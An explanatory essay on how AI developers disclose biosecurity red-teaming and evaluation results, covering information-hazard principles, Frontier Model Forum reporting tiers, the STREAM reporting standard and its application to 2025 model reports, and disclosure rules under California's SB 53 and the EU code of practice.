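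The harm depends on what the developer publishes. A detailed answer can teach an attacker something new, and even a question can draw attention to a promising subject. A working jailbreak lets anyone past a model's safeguards until the developer blocks it. Questions posted online can also end up in later models' training data, which ruins a test that experts took a long time to write, though it does not directly help an attacker.

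### Principles from biology

Biologists were debating how much to share before the question came up for language models. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) argues that the usual choice between openness and secrecy is too simple, because most biological information is neither wholly safe nor wholly dangerous, and the danger depends partly on who might use it.

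"Information Hazards in Biotechnology" (Lewis et al., 2019) proposes three principles. Researchers should try to predict, before they begin a project, whether it will produce hazardous information. They should consider how much that information would help people with good intentions and people with bad ones. If they disclose it, they should do so in the way that most disadvantages malicious people.

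It is important to predict early whether research will produce dangerous knowledge, because trying to keep it secret later can backfire. A public dispute over whether a paper should have been published draws attention to the paper, and attackers can learn from it which approaches experts fear. Prediction is fairly easy in red-teaming because the organisers are deliberately looking for dangerous knowledge and can agree on rules for handling the records before testing starts.

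Lewis and colleagues judge how much a piece of information would help an attacker by comparing it with what is already widely available. When a project needs several pieces of knowledge, they treat the one that is hardest to discover as the most hazardous. They also distinguish between a few sophisticated adversaries, who probably know anything easy already, and a large number of unskilled ones, who may get stuck at a step that any specialist finds trivial. Much of the worry about language models concerns unskilled people, so the fact that experts already know something is a weak reason for publishing a transcript that contains it.

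### What each part of a test report gives away

A test report contains very different kinds of information, and most of the useful details are not the dangerous ones.

| Part of the report | What readers gain | What disclosure risks |
|---|---|---|
| Testers' backgrounds, numbers and hours | They can judge whether the testers were likely to find a problem | Very little, unless it identifies individuals |
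| Model version and the safeguards switched on | They can tell whether the result applies to the public model | Little, unless it singles out a capable model with poor safeguards |
| Number of questions, scoring method and overall scores | They can work out the size of an effect and its margin of error | Little, although a very high score could advertise a model |
| Prompting, tools and extra training used to get the best from the model | They can tell a weak model from a weak effort by the testers | An attacker could copy the methods, and so could a competitor |
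| Detailed attack scenarios and scores by topic | They can judge whether the test measures the real danger | An attacker learns what experts fear and where the model helps most |
| Questions, answer keys and transcripts | They can check the relevance of the questions and the marking | Hazardous knowledge, working jailbreaks and contamination of later tests |

Readers can learn a lot about a study from the first three rows alone, without needing the test questions. RAND's published scores were enough to show that its study could not rule out a moderate effect, and Gary Marcus based most of his criticism of OpenAI's study on the company's account of its statistics.

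The same three rows do not show whether the score means what the developer thinks it means. The questions might be easy to answer with a search engine or have little to do with weapons, and the answer key might contain mistakes. Outsiders can check whether a conclusion follows from the scores, but they have to trust the developer about the quality of the test.

Publishing one example question, with the sensitive words removed, would help readers see how difficult the test is and what kind of thinking it requires. It would have little effect on later scores, because a model that memorises one question out of 100 gains at most one percentage point, unless other questions closely resemble the published one.

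### Where the comparison with computer security fails

Computer security has a well-established custom called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells the maker privately, the maker repairs it, and the researcher then publishes the details. Users who install the repair before publication are protected from the flaw, and other programmers can learn from the mistake. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* cites this custom as a precedent for AI developers.

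It suits jailbreaks reasonably well because the developer can change the model or its filters, though nobody can be certain the change will stop similar attacks. Companies still handle jailbreaks and ordinary security flaws separately. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers security flaws, Anthropic excludes adversarial testing of its models and asks people to send jailbreaks to a different address, with enough detail for staff to reproduce them.

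Dangerous biological knowledge is harder to fit into this scheme. A software patch makes the old instructions for an attack useless on machines that have it. When experts find that a model can explain something hazardous, the developer can train it to refuse, but the explanation remains correct. If a transcript is already public, the information in it may still help someone using another company's model or no model at all. The developer also cannot take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

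In biology, the closest equivalent to a fix might be a new treatment or tighter control of materials. The developer cannot provide either one, and both could take years. So there is often no obvious date after which publication becomes safe.

James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, faced this problem while preparing a report on how well DNA suppliers screen their orders. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Diggans explained that the company had started with a standard framework for assessing computer vulnerabilities, which helped but did not cover all the risks of computational biology.

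### The case against secrecy

Keeping hazardous information secret can also hide mistakes. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 case in which researchers reported a new toxin that existing treatments could not counter. The researchers therefore withheld its genetic sequence, which also severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually tested samples, their results contradicted the original claims about how new the toxin was and whether existing treatments worked.

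A mistake in a secret model test could last a long time because nobody outside the company could notice it. If the answer key is wrong, a developer might restrict a harmless model or release a dangerous one.

The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours collected the views of 11 anonymous biosecurity experts in *How can we manage infohazards in biosecurity?* One had struggled even to define the problem they were supposed to be solving, because colleagues would not spell it out. This expert thought secrecy led people to overestimate some risks and underestimate others, and kept useful people out of the field. Another complained that governments withhold information that companies need to screen DNA orders.

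A third expert thought a few people in biosecurity had gained a great deal of influence by citing information hazards. The expert worried that others trusted these people too much, because they often made mistakes on other subjects, where the expert could check their reasoning.

Others in the group favoured more caution. One feared attention hazards, where talk about a danger may inspire people to try it, and pointed out that in the early 1940s even the possibility of an atomic bomb was a closely guarded secret. There is some historical support for this fear, as Lewis and colleagues report that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. But one of the experts thought exaggerated stories were far more inspiring than an honest account of how slow, expensive and unreliable such weapons are.

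Eleven anonymous interviews can show the range of opinion but not how common each view is. Still, concern about attention hazards is a better reason to avoid alarming headlines than to withhold methods and scores, since details such as sample size are unlikely to draw anyone to terrorism. By this standard, Anthropic's choices in its 2023 announcements were partly wrong. It publicised a frightening forecast but withheld overall scores that could have put the forecast in proportion.

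A developer that asks for trust also has a product to sell. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) notes that Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, tobacco companies funded flawed research, and Merck obscured worrying data about a painkiller for five years. It does not accuse any AI developer of doing the same, but these cases are good reason to want a company's evidence as well as its conclusions.

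### Who decides what is too dangerous

Reviewers can disagree sharply about how much of a particular document is safe to share. When Diggans and colleagues asked experts to review their report, opinions varied with each reviewer's tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the team kept removing information until everyone was satisfied. Diggans told the National Academies workshop that the field needed more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant hazard.

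Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, had a much easier time getting outside reviewers to agree with one another. The company asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks and ignore hypothetical ones, and they agreed fairly readily. This may only be because the instructions excluded the subjects on which people disagree, but it suggests that a developer can influence reviewers' answers through the instructions it gives them.

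RAND has tried to make such decisions more systematic. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from its Meselson Center, applies the first principle of Lewis and colleagues by having researchers assess a project while they write the proposal, early in the work and at the end. They rate the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, then use a grid of the two ratings to place the project in one of four categories, from no risk to critical risk. A team might then publish everything, leave out some methods or data or, in rare cases, stop the work.

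Organizational leaders and an independent reviewing body check the researchers' ratings. This should catch some cases in which a team is too attached to its own results. But the numerical ratings are still opinions, and RAND acknowledges that the system relies heavily on self-regulation.

### Warnings to governments and other developers

In July 2023, Anthropic was briefing governments and other developers on the details it had left out of its public post. It was also piloting what it called a responsible disclosure process, through which developers would tell one another about significant risks they had found and ways to reduce them.

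Sharing findings between developers makes sense because they build similar models. If biologists find that one company's model is unexpectedly good at something dangerous, its competitors should probably test for the same ability, and they can do so sooner if someone tells them where to look. If the remedy is shared too, each company does not have to invent its own. Anthropic admitted that nobody yet knew the best way to run such a process. It promised to share what it learned with governments and other laboratories, but made no such promise to the public.

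That October, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they were developing a disclosure process through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), some of the companies had already discovered capabilities and remedies related to national security, which could serve as a case study.

The members of the Frontier Model Forum did not reach a formal agreement on sharing information until March 2025. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all of them had signed, after a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers on what the agreement should cover. Antitrust law may be one reason it took so long, since competitors have to be careful about it when they exchange information.

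The arrangement covers jailbreaks and other weaknesses, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update a year later, reported that members had exchanged all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

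The update gives no figures for how often or how quickly companies shared findings, or what changed as a result. Outsiders know that the channel exists and that its members are pleased with it, but not whether a company would use it to report something embarrassing about a model it was about to release.

Briefings to governments have a similar weakness, in that officials learn mainly what the company chooses to tell them. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes these briefings as voluntary and often informal, with both sides agreeing on what would be useful to share. The same flexibility may let a developer share preliminary red-teaming results before it is sure of them.

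### Private questions

Keeping test questions private guards against both misuse and contamination, and UK AISI and several developers did this with their biology tests. Secrecy offers more protection when an outside tester withholds the questions from the developer, because the developer then cannot train its model to pass. A developer that holds the questions itself could still do so, and the public cannot check the test.

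A private test may also have become too easy since it was written, and readers would have no way of knowing. The test's holder can reduce this problem by reporting how experts score on the same questions and how well different markers agree. UK AISI published both figures in May 2024 without releasing the test. Later that year, it tested models before their release but withheld its biology findings.

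### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, guidance on what developers should disclose about biology tests. It sorts the contents of a report by audience.

The Forum recommends publishing the research question, the general field of biology, the broad method, the participants' expertise, the models tested, the method of analysis, the main findings and the study's limitations. It also wants developers to publish example tasks if they are safe, and one question from each benchmark, with hazardous details removed.

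A smaller circle, such as government agencies, trusted researchers and other developers, would receive full attack scenarios, detailed methods and a detailed interpretation of the results. The Forum would restrict specific weaknesses in a model, private question sets and the data used to make a model better at biology to only those directly responsible for reducing the risk, such as the model's developer and, where appropriate, a government agency. Details of a weakness could circulate more widely once the developer had fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

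That last rule comes from computer security. Its twelve-month limit is reasonable for a jailbreak that the company has blocked, but not for information that would be just as useful to an attacker a year later.

The Forum marks four of the eleven public items as dependent on the results: the models tested, the example tasks, the method of analysis and the main findings. A company that finds a serious weakness might therefore withhold the name of the model or the finding itself. This is sensible in any single case, but if developers publish reassuring results in full and alarming ones only in outline, people who read everything available will underestimate the risk.

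Some experts consulted by the Forum favor more openness when a developer claims that its model *cannot* do something dangerous. Such a claim is often the main argument for releasing the model, so outsiders need to be able to examine it. The details should also be less hazardous, since the model apparently failed the test. The test questions may still be sensitive, however, because an attacker can learn from them what to ask a better model later.

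The Forum's guidance covers reports by its own member companies, and some of its reasons for secrecy are commercial. For example, it wants to protect training data partly because the data can be proprietary. Companies are entitled to keep trade secrets, but leaving one out of a report does not mean that publishing it would have created a security risk.

### STREAM

Five months later, McCaslin and colleagues, from organizations including METR, SecureBio and the research institute GovAI, proposed a more demanding standard called STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"). They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers only chemistry and biology benchmarks, not expert probing or uplift trials, which produced most of the best-known biology findings of 2023 and 2024.

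STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: how a test relates to a real threat, how its makers wrote and marked it, how testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model scored, how people scored, and how the developer interpreted the results. A report earns one point for fully satisfying a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum requirement, and no points otherwise.

Several criteria address faults that made earlier announcements hard to judge. Developers should state which scores would show that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, and whether they set those scores before running the test. They should report how many times they ran the test and how uncertain the score is. They should disclose how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreement about what the results meant.

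McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body makes a statement about them in the report. For instance, a company might keep its prompting methods secret while an outside tester confirms that they were good.

Review by an outside body is probably the best available answer to the dilemma, since it adds an independent check without adding many readers. The outside body needs expertise, enough time before the release, and the freedom to report that the company did a poor job. Government institutes have the expertise, but in 2024 they had little time.

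STREAM also measures only how well a company describes its tests. A company could score full marks for clearly describing a useless test, although readers would at least be able to tell from the description that it was useless.

### How the reports of 2025 measured up

Three of STREAM's creators then applied it to reports published before the standard existed. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed of that spring. Two analysts judged most of the tests separately and settled disagreements with the third's help. The companies could object before the team finished its assessment.

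Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partly. No report met any of the remaining seven. The table shows how many of the applicable criteria each company met at least partly in its best-described test.

| Report | Criteria met at least partly | Criteria that applied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 | 20 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 23 | 48% |
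| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 19 | 26% |

OpenAI did about as well as Anthropic when OpenAI is judged by its best-described test, even though Anthropic described more than twice as many biological tests. The number of tests in a report is therefore a poor guide to how well the report explains them. But OpenAI's description of another test met only 8 of 22 criteria.

Some omissions had nothing to do with security. Google DeepMind published a chart comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test. Even so, the chart was far more informative with these scores, which were already public.

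A less obvious problem with OpenAI's report was that it did not explain what an easier test format might conceal. On a version of SecureBio's virology test in which models choose one answer, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, suggesting no improvement. When SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI could not have followed this recommendation, which SecureBio had not yet published, and it did disclose the format it used. But a sentence about the format's limitations would have helped readers without helping an attacker.

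The companies could also have copied one another's reporting. Google DeepMind gave margins of error for the virology test but left out the human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the human scores but left out the margins of error.

None of the reports included an example question. Anthropic's report described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, but Reed and colleagues could not tell from the description whether it required a model to recall facts or to plan. Security concerns don't fully explain the missing examples, because OpenAI had published a partly redacted one in its January 2024 study. The reports also didn't fully describe how testers elicited the models' best performance, and no developer clearly stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

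Prompting methods are the hardest of these gaps to close because the industry is divided over whether to publish them. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers would limit them to trusted experts, but the Forum notes that many experts want them to be public. It suggests that developers could at least publish the hours spent and the general approach, which would help readers judge a low score without revealing the exact methods.

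Three reports are a small sample, and the analysts applied a standard they had helped write. They admit that reasonable people could disagree with some of their judgements. They also have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time. The individual examples are stronger evidence than the totals because readers can check them against the reports.

### What the law requires

Until 2025, American developers could largely choose what to tell the public. California's SB 53, which became law that September, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a report before or when they release a new frontier model. The report, which can be a system card, must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

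The law lets developers remove information to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without defeating the purpose of removing it, and keep the full version for five years. In 2023, readers often could not tell whether a company had left something out because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing. Under the law, they should at least get a stated reason. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

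A summary can still be very short. The law does not specify sample sizes, scoring methods or margins of error, and a developer could report "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" as none. California encourages but does not require developers to follow the industry's best practices in these reports.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. For weapons, it covers expert-level help that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form from another source. In 2023, OpenAI worried mainly that GPT-4 made public but hard-to-find information easier to get, and that risk might well fall outside this definition. For cyber attacks, the definition covers a model acting without meaningful human oversight, so developers may not have to report on how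 much a model helps a human hacker.

California also receives some information in confidence. Large developers have to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

The European Union relies more heavily on reports to a regulator. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most advanced models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them one way to comply. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code agree to assess serious risks before release and report to the EU's AI Office, which must respect the confidentiality of what it receives. The lead drafters expected these obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

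The code requires signatories to disclose much less publicly. They must publish a summary of their safety framework and model reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Open Data Institute's *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency?* criticised the code for not requiring companies to publish the general model documentation covered in a separate chapter.

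European regulators can therefore see more than European readers, and they have stronger powers than the institutes that tested models in 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission was due to gain powers to demand information, access models and order recalls in August 2026. It could then check withheld details without relying on a developer's goodwill, provided it hires enough people who understand biology and computer security. The code's drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff.
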